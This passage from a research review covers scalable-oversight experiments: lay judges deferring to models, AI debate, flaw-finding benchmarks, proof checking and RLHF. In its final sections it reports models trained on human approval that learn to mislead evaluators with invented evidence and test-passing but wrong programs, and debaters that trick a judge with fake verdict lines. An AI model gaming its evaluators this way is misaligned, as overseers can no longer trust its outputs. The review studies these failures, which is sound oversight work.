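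The experiment counted only four people for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person in each group who did better unaided than the model. This fits the sandwiching design but makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no one could tell them in real oversight. They hardly improved from the first half to the second, so this feedback probably didn't teach them much.

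### Longer conversations, more mistakes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations with the model went with worse answers on MMLU. The opposite might be expected if questioning the model exposed its errors. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Clearing the conversation, which participants had recommended as part of cross-examination, also went with more errors. The same patterns appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

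Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a much simpler strategy, which was to answer the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. The model is right on 80% of the questions the judge knows and 60% of the others. Their scores are then:

$$\text{Judge alone: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 47.5\%$$

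$$\text{Model alone: } 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 66\%$$

$$\text{Judge who defers when unsure: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 72\%$$

The judge and the model together answer more questions correctly than either does alone, even though the judge hasn't checked any of the model's explanations. Out of 100 questions, the judge corrects the model on six, all of which the judge could have answered alone. On the 70 questions the judge doesn't know, the model makes 28 mistakes and the judge accepts all of them.

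The advantage also disappears as models improve. If the judge knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $a$ of those questions, the pair beats the model by

$$k(1 - a)$$

That is 6 points in the example. It falls to 0.3 points once the model is right on 99% of the questions the judge knows, even if the model still makes all 28 mistakes on the rest.

This strategy could produce the MMLU results above. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, guessing whenever they don't know the answer, must know about 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 77% of the questions they knew and 57% of the others, it would score about 66% alone, and the person would score about 75% by deferring to it on the others, as in the experiment. Those two accuracy rates are plausible for a model of that time, but nobody has measured them, and other strategies could give the same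 totals.

The link between long conversations and errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. People ask more about hard questions, so they could make more mistakes in long conversations even if every message helped. The transcripts show that the gains on MMLU didn't require checking, but some people may still have checked.

Deference based on what people already know can't explain the results of the reading task, since nobody knew the story beforehand. In that task, conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy. Participants checked the model by asking it for quotations and searching the text for them, which requires no special training.

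### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two well-known biases could make people defer to the model even when they intend to check its explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

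A reader with automation bias might accept the false potassium explanation just because a model wrote it. Confirmation bias can mislead even a reader who does some research. The fact that insulin lowers potassium in the blood fits the true and false explanations equally well, but a reader who expects the model to be right may count it as support for the false step.

Assigned consultancy is a poor way to study this kind of trust, because judges gain nothing by trusting the adviser. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with models that were right on 75% of the questions. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, the same fields as the CELS part of *FindTheFlaws*.

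### Chatting with a model that is usually right

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They made a guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. The instructions recommended the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half of the people also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer, in effect a single-turn debate.

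The model scored 75% when the researchers asked it directly. People scored 69% after talking to it, which was significantly worse than the model. People who had also read the two arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score or the other group's.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives enough detail to work out why people were less accurate than the model. Each person received exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, so there were 192 such questions and 576 on which it was right. People answered 72 of the 192 correctly, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected the model's correct answer on roughly 100 of the 576, which outweighed that gain.

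Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and $f$ the share of its right answers that they abandon. People beat the model only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a f, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With a model that is right 75% of the time, people improve on accepting every answer only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In this experiment they were only about twice as likely. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely. Someone with a modest ability to spot errors can therefore improve on a poor model but will do better to defer to a good one, unless missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

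Some people did check the model's answers. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people gave the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So people made good use of their questions in about a fifth of the 192 cases where the model needed correcting. In another 20 conversations, the model had argued for the right answer, and the rest included slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives skilfully.

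Reading both arguments seemed to make people defer less to the model. They moved less towards its answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is what advocates of debate would expect. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

The most successful questioner may not have been checking either. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate that participant's unusually long conversations, its score on similar questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchange mostly gave the model more chances to reconsider its answer. That is useful, but it depends on the model's ability to correct itself.

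### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first experiment could consult only the model and spent about seven minutes on a question. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks and paid them at least $17.50 per question. Participants first gave their own estimate. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and revised the estimate again. Participants did up to 1,700 hours of research in total.

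Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about the best Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the model recommended looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs first. It gave low priority to checking whether the sentence had nuances that a literal translation would miss.

People with this guidance were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and the model 75%. The difference between the two groups of people was not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough that a sizeable benefit would probably have shown up. In the first of two waves, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. This didn't happen in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for right answers.

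Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly and judged that, on average, only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for suggestions the model had marked as high priority. A participant who worked through all six suggestions in 20 minutes would have had just over three minutes for each, and many suggestions needed much longer.

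### Why confidence rose in wrong answers

The most worrying result is that people became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so the research had some use. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

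Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to trust an answer a little more. Suppose a judge gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right. If the answer is right, 20 minutes of research will turn up no apparent contradiction 95% of the time. If it is wrong, the research will still turn up nothing 80% of the time, because the subject is hard. A judge who finds nothing should then believe the answer with probability

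$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.80} \approx 78\%$$

So a perfectly reasonable judge will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. But this can't be true on average. In the 20% of cases where research does contradict a wrong answer, the judge's confidence should fall to about 43%. Across all the wrong answers, it should average

$$0.80 \times 78\% + 0.20 \times 43\% \approx 71\%$$

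which is lower than the 75% the judge started with. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up instead. They probably treated the lack of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was, as confirmation bias would predict. Part of the rise could also have come from people who had at first trusted the model less than its record deserved.

The guidance didn't correct this. People who had it moved just as far towards the model's wrong answers as those who didn't, and less far towards its right ones. The extra questions therefore made them somewhat more doubtful only when the model was right.

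Recchia and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions. They tested two simple protocols with lay judges and two-option questions, and they did not test multi-turn debate. Experts might find the explanations easier to evaluate and show less bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models now. A current model would probably write better guidance, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to find.

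### Debates about scientific discoveries

Carro, Mester and colleagues report a more encouraging experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets around other stars. People first gave their general view of the topic, then chose between two more specific statements about it.

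For example, one statement about supersonic aircraft was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The other, which was false, was that the government supported only exploratory research and gave up when supersonic passenger flight proved unviable. Someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew will tend to choose the false statement.

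Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement for three rounds of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, people instead questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement. Afterwards everyone chose again, and some people then discussed the claim in a group.

| Condition | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
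|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). None of the other changes in the table is significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 92 people in the second row, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way.

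In consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, which is roughly what would happen if people followed the adviser whichever statement it argued for. As with the online research, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger rise than after a debate.

The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate achieved. That group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the others started close to it. After the debate, 53 of its 92 members were right, compared with the 46 expected by chance. Combining the three groups that read a debate and then judged the same claim gives a more reliable estimate. Their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, with 58 switches to the true statement and 25 to the false one, so debate does seem to have helped, by about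 ten points.

In the simple debate condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among participants who began with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the right one. Neither change is significant by itself. After the debate, participants with the wrong general belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one.

### Talking it over

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After reading a debate, some people discussed it for up to ten minutes in chat rooms with two to four participants and a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not change their accuracy but made them more confident.

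In the hybrid protocol, each person discussed the debate with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One argued for the true statement and the other for the false one, and the researchers didn't tell people what they were talking to. Human accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 57.1% at the end, which could easily be chance. The models also acted as judges, and they lost most of the accuracy they had gained from the debate during the discussion.

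Voting without discussion looked better. The researchers grouped the separate answers of people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer as each group's verdict. These verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figure after the debate was 65.3%. Both gains are significant. Confidence was useful because people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

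Debate helped model judges less consistently than it helped people. With no beliefs planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so debate could add little.

### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments measure success differently, so they seem to disagree about whether a simple form of help makes people better judges. Carro and colleagues compare people with their own earlier answers. By that measure, the people who chatted with GPT-3.5 also improved, from 55% to 71%. Recchia and colleagues count this as a failure because the model alone scored 75%.

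Carro and colleagues did not use the same standard, and debate would have fallen far short of it. Gemini 3 Flash chose the true statement 93% of the time before reading anything, so people who simply accepted its answers would have done much better than those who read a debate, about 59% of whom were right. The experiment still shows that people can use a debate to tell truth from falsehood to some extent.

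People also had different reasons to defer. GPT-4's readers knew which answer it preferred and that it was usually right. In a debate between two copies of one model, trust in the model doesn't favour either answer, so the judge has to compare the arguments or fall back on an earlier belief. That may be why reading arguments for both answers reduced deference in the chat experiment, although it didn't help people enough to outperform the model.

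Whether judges can check an explanation also depends on the kind of question. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who remembers Concorde, or finds the detail convincing, can decide the question without any training in aviation. Questions of evidence law or surgery seldom depend on one familiar fact. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, but they acknowledge that their questions needed little reasoning and that no domain experts had verified the statements.

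A direct test would have people judge hard expert questions, some after a debate and some after hearing from a strong model that chose its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with such a model. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the consultant model defended an assigned answer, so it doesn't fill this gap.

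The experiments with GPT-4 are the closer match for someone who wants to check a particular explanation. The reader already knows the model's answer, because the explanation argues for it. Hiding the answer may not help if the reader can guess it. Asking readers to give their own answer first isn't enough either, since the participants in both of Recchia's experiments had recorded an estimate before they saw the model's answer.

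## Do checkers find the real flaw or only reach the right verdict?

A checker can reach the right verdict by deferring to a model that is right, or by luck, since there are only two verdicts. Tossing a coin would reject half of all flawed explanations, while picking one of ten steps at random would identify the false one only a tenth of the time.

A checker may also rely on a shortcut, such as rejecting vague explanations because flawed ones tend to be vague. Its verdicts will be good until it meets a model that writes precise falsehoods. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* partly to detect shortcuts like this. A wrong objection also does damage when someone acts on it. An author who believed Ben's objection to the potassium explanation would rewrite the sound step 2 and leave the false step 3 unchanged.

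### The *FindTheFlaws* scores

Recchia and colleagues showed each model a question with an explanation and had it answer "correct" or "flawed". If the explanation was flawed, a grading model compared the error the checker reported with the expert's description. The table gives the best result on each measure, so the results may come from different models. The column for approving everything shows the F1 of a checker that always answers "correct".

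| Dataset | F1, best model | F1, baseline | F1, approving everything | Flaw named, best model | Flaw named, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 0.67 | 69% | 79% (a model) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 0.67 | 87% | 91% (a model) |
| Python650, programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 77% | 60% |
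| Python650, right verdict for faulty reasons | – | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| CELS Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% |

The type of baseline varies. For the science and theorem questions, it is o3's score when given the correct solution, and there is no human score. The best model without the solution scored 10 points lower on the science questions, so it probably missed some errors that it would have caught by comparing against the solution.

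On Adversarial MedQA, the best model did far better on both measures than the human baseline, which is a single clinician. Recchia and colleagues report that the clinicians accepted 92% of the correct explanations but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. They were judged against a reference that combined the views of several clinicians, and a group might have done better. On the surgery questions, where the baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians, people and the best model scored about the same. However, the human score for naming flaws on those questions comes from only 39 flawed sentences, so a difference of a few points in either direction means little.

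The models improved quickly. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best model named 72% of the errors in Lojban sentences, compared with 87% for the human expert. The later version added o3, which matched the expert.

### Right rejections for other reasons

The first version also reports each model's results separately, which shows how often a model rejected a flawed explanation without naming the expert's error. These are the results for the science questions in GPQA Diamond Plus:

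| Model | Correct explanations rejected | Flawed explanations rejected | Expert's error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 45% | 96% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 92% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 75% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 68% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly every flawed explanation, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones. It presumably rejected some of the flawed explanations for similarly unfounded reasons, and those verdicts still count as correct.

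The labels cause some of the mismatches. Suppose a checker that has really found the error agrees with the author about its location 79% of the time, as o3 did. Then 96% correct rejections would yield about 76% matches. The actual figure for o3-mini was 62%, so disagreement about location seems to explain only part of the gap.

The main F1 score is also misleading here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.53, below the 0.67 for approving everything, although two thirds of its verdicts were right. Its macro-F1 works out at 0.64, compared with 0.33 for approving everything. A checker can score a low F1 on this dataset by objecting too often, while the weaker models on Adversarial MedQA mostly objected too rarely. Llama rejected 24% of the flawed medical explanations and named the clinician's error in 5%, so roughly four in five of its correct rejections gave some other reason.

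### When the verdict is right and the reasoning is faulty

The lowest scores in *FindTheFlaws* are on arguments that reach the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. This case matters in ordinary use because, when a model is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten of its explanations accompany right answers.

One of the programs is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It sorts the heights and then skips any height that equals the previous one. If two of the top three mountains are equally tall, it prints only two numbers. A model wrote one argument that the program works and one that it doesn't:

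- The first argument mentions the check for equal heights but calls it harmless. Both annotators quoted this sentence and explained that the check can make the program leave out a height.
- The second argument blames the same check and concludes that the program is flawed. One annotator commented that this was somewhat correct but should be more specific.

The first argument has a clear error. The complaint about the second is reasonable, but another programmer could just as reasonably have accepted the argument.

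The human score of 26% measures how often two programmers make the same complaint. Recchia and colleagues used the comments of the annotator who had found a flaw as the reference and the other annotator's comments as the baseline. In most of these cases the other annotator had found nothing wrong and so couldn't match the reference, which meant the baseline had to be below 50%. The score doesn't show that programmers miss three quarters of the real errors, because the annotator who saw no problem may sometimes have been right.

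The best model's 40% has the same limitation. The model agreed with the annotator who made the complaint more often than the second annotator did, but nobody knows what a perfect checker would score. To find out, an expert would have to review the disputed arguments and decide which complaints describe real errors.

Still, ambiguous labels are probably not the whole explanation. Recchia and colleagues read through common failures and found that both models and annotators had often missed subtle errors in arguments for the right verdict. A plausible reason is that a checker has nothing prompting it to look for errors in an argument that agrees with its own conclusion. If the checker has instead worked out that a program fails, any argument that the program is correct must contain an error, and the checker can search for it.

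### The model that compares the answers

Recchia and colleagues call their grading model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models they tested included both of these. They acknowledge that the grader may favour certain styles of description.

Under their instructions, the grader could accept a match only if both texts explicitly mentioned the same errors, so a checker that described the right error in unfamiliar terms could lose the point. The instructions included no penalty for extra objections, so a checker that listed five suspicious steps had more chances to include the expert's. Because models usually write long, step-by-step reviews while busy annotators write a sentence or two, the lack of a penalty could have inflated the models' advantage over people, though there is no estimate of how much.

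A grader can judge well whether a checker found the real flaw if the reference is detailed enough. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compare checkers' objections to mathematical proofs with experts' full written analyses. The model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

### Proofs in 2026

The newest model in the *FindTheFlaws* tests came out in May 2025. Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses and doctoral exams. People with PhD-level training in mathematics had marked the errors.

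| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the experts' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

A quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections, roughly 75 proofs, failed the comparison with the experts' reasons. The grader's mistakes can't account for this, because a disagreement rate of 3.3% would amount to only about 29 of the 888 proofs.

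Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reason matched the experts' 92% of the time. It might suit someone with little time to follow up objections, but GPT-5.5 would still be the better choice when missing an error would be serious.

GPT-5.5's mistakes on valid proofs suggest where its mismatched reasons come from. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated things like a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The same complaint about an invalid proof would have led to the right verdict without identifying the real flaw.

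These proofs are harder to check than most, because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed. The percentages therefore don't apply to proofs in general.

Kong and colleagues also changed what counts as finding the error. Earlier datasets often recorded only the first wrong step, but in a long proof that step may be a slip in notation, and the mistake that invalidates the argument may come several pages later. They therefore had their experts read every proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones.

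Scoring checkers on whether they find the first error is also difficult because a mistake may become visible only later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a checker that goes through an argument in order may reject a later step because the consequences show there. For example, an explanation might convert milligrams to grams wrongly in step 2 and arrive at an absurd dose in step 5. A checker that objects to the dose has noticed a real problem, but gets no credit if step 2 is labeled as the first error.

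### Errors that referees found

Research mathematics is a harder test. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used referee reports from the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians reviewed proofs by AI systems. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 errors in total. A checker that rejected all 16 would get 81% of the verdicts right, so this set is useful mainly for testing whether a checker identifies the errors.

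GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof and reported problems. About three quarters of its objections matched a problem a referee had raised. Barkallah and colleagues then had it rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and the reasoning between them, and check the modules separately. A single run of this method found 66% of the errors and was about as precise as before. Repeated checks found 71%. There were 24 errors, so the increase from 54% to 66% means about three more were found.

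Their example from an Olympiad problem shows why the rewriting may help. An early result is that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, because the set could contain 2 and −3. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result only roughly. The rewritten version puts its exact wording beside the step that misuses it.

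Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight attempts, with or without the rewriting. It only had to identify the theorem or lemma containing the error, not explain what was wrong. The model also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or didn't mention.

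### How often right answers rest on wrong reasons

Medical experts have found many false steps in explanations that came with right answers. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, yet experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its explanations. If both figures cover the same cases, at least about 63% combined a right diagnosis with a false step. These figures don't show how many of the errors were serious, and a long explanation can contain a false step that hardly matters.

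*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests open models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. It uses a narrower measure, counting how often a model that chose the right option had ruled out another for a wrong reason. This happened in 38% of the right answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, and in 13 to 19% of those from three larger models. In one case, the model missed that pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbed fingers. The models were no less confident when their reasons were wrong, so a reader couldn't have used their confidence as a warning. Another model graded the reasons and sometimes misread those about negatively worded options, so all these rates are somewhat too high.

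Doctors can see differences in quality between explanations that reach the same correct answer. For *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared two models' explanations of 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians didn't know which model had written which explanation, and they preferred the reasoning of the model that the project had trained on clinical guidelines. Two physicians and 30 cases provide only modest evidence for that model, but using only cases that both models diagnosed correctly is a good way to study explanations separately from answers.

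Some medical errors are hard to find because the explanation leaves something out, such as an allergy check, and a reader who doesn't know that it belongs there won't notice it's missing. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 general and medical models as critics of medical reasoning with inserted errors. The best, GPT-5.4, reached a macro-F1 of 75.4% over individual steps. A small model they trained on similar examples reached 86.6%, but it still missed nearly half of the errors that omitted a necessary earlier step and about a third of those that omitted a safety check.

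### What expert labels are worth when models score higher

If a model outscores a single expert against an expert-made reference, it agrees with the group more often than that expert does. This is good evidence that the model checks well, but it doesn't show who is right when the model and the group disagree.

Suppose the experts' verdicts are right with probability $r$ and the checker's with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent. The checker will then agree with the experts with probability

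$$rc + (1-r)(1-c)$$

If expert labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect checker scored against them gets 90%, and a checker that is right 95% of the time gets 86% if its mistakes are independent of the experts'. A checker that makes exactly the experts' mistakes is right only 90% of the time but scores 100%. So once checkers are more accurate than the labels, a higher score may just mean that a checker shares more of the experts' errors.

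The labels are still good enough for testing methods that help weaker judges. Recchia and colleagues suggest using a weak model such as Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and a stronger one as the system it oversees. The labels then need to be clearly more reliable than the judge, which is much easier to achieve than being more reliable than the best model.

Expert labels also remain useful for training. Kong and colleagues trained a fairly small model to check proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations. In a held-out test, it rejected 67% of invalid proofs when trained with rewards only for right verdicts, and 72% when also rewarded for reasons that matched the experts'. It accepted about as many valid proofs either way. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections could be chance. After further changes, including a rule that a proof must pass eight separate checks, the model gave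 better verdicts overall than GPT-5.5. In the medical experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training on physician-reviewed data raised the share of wrong steps caught by about 6.5 points and cut false alarms on sound explanations from 5.6% to 2.1%.

When nobody has labelled the errors, researchers can insert known errors into sound reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) does this with explanations of software vulnerabilities.

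Researchers have also begun to use models to decide which expert labels to keep. Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 cases that failed this vote. The rule surely removed many mistakes by tired reviewers. It also removed any case in which a physician had noticed something that most of the models missed, and those are the cases where an expert is hardest to replace. A second physician could estimate the number of such cases by reviewing a sample of the 1,600.

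## Does training on judges' verdicts make explanations more correct or only more convincing?

A judge who wrongly accepts a finished explanation ends up with one false belief. If developers use the verdict as a reward in training, the mistake also affects what the model writes afterwards, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts. If a lay judge can't tell the two versions of the potassium explanation apart, training on their verdicts won't favour the true one, and if they find the false version slightly smoother, training will favour that one.

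Let $c$ be the share of the model's explanations that are correct, $a$ the rate at which the judge accepts correct explanations, and $b$ the rate at which the judge accepts flawed ones. The judge's approval rate is

$$ca + (1-c)b$$

Training raises the approval rate, and it can do so by making more explanations correct (a higher $c$), by getting the judge to accept more of the correct ones, or by making incorrect ones more convincing (a higher $b$). Suppose half the explanations are correct and the judge accepts 80% of those. If $b$, the share of incorrect explanations the judge accepts, rises from 40% to 65%, approval rises from 60% to about 73%, but the share of accepted explanations that are correct falls from 67% to 55%.

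### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to spot errors when nobody has told the model to mislead them.

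In the reading task, a small open model chose between two answers to a *QuALITY* question and argued for its choice. The reward imitated people's verdicts on such arguments in one version and, in another, the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. For programs, evaluators in a pilot ran only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

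Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
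| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval came from $b$. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and drifted into defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and the evidence it invented sounded relevant. Its wrong programs passed all the tests evaluators thought to write and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on those tests even more.

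Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than training itself, therefore seems responsible for the misleading errors. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. The evaluators also had no critic or opposing debater to help them, a gap that debate is meant to fill.

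### Early attempts to train debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. Each side gave one opening statement without seeing the other's. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, the rewards were

$$r_A = z_A - z_B, \qquad r_B = z_B - z_A$$

The debaters learned to win more often. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but this gain came from training the judge on the right answers at the same time. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the judge that saw the debates had learned something about evaluating arguments. Stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to better verdicts.

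*NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge was easy to exploit. The debater with the wrong answer could restate the question and its own answer at the start and end of its speech, or finish with a line that looked like the judge's verdict. Either trick raised the judge's error rate by ten points. Training the judge on human verdicts removed both weaknesses.

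The group also introduced a better baseline called double consultancy. Models train to persuade a judge who reads only one side, but in the test the judge reads an argument for each answer. In single-turn debates, where each debater makes one speech, the judge did better with more skilled debaters, as advocates of debate had hoped. Double consultancy produced almost the same trend, and its overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from debate's (p = 0.38). Most of the benefit came from reading both sides. Training the models against an opponent added nothing measurable, though the debaters had no chance to reply to each other.

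### Two turns and a small gain

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added a second turn. Their debaters came from Llama 3 8B, and the judge was the GPT-4-Turbo model trained on human verdicts. Training worked as follows:

1. The debater writes two versions of the same speech.
2. The debate continues from each version to the end.
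3. Each version's reward is the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer.
4. Training makes the version with the higher reward more likely.

The size of the difference matters in the last step. If the two versions earn rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, training aims for a model that prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

The researchers used $\gamma = 7$ for debate. A speech that leaves the judge at 70% instead of 60% gets a target of 67%, and one that leaves the judge at 90% instead of 30% gets a target above 98%. The procedure never uses the right answer to the question.

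The debaters' estimated win rate rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The model trained as a lone consultant also became more persuasive (the judge sided with it 50% of the time, up from 36%), but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story. The consultant quoted 70% less, though that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had partly learned what works on the trained judge in particular.

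Accuracy averaged over the stages of training shows how much each ingredient contributed:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Both consultants separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Reading both sides and comparing them accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the first row and the last. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that replies affected the verdicts, and single-turn debates gave equally accurate results. An opponent may still help during training by making repetition and unsupported claims less rewarding.

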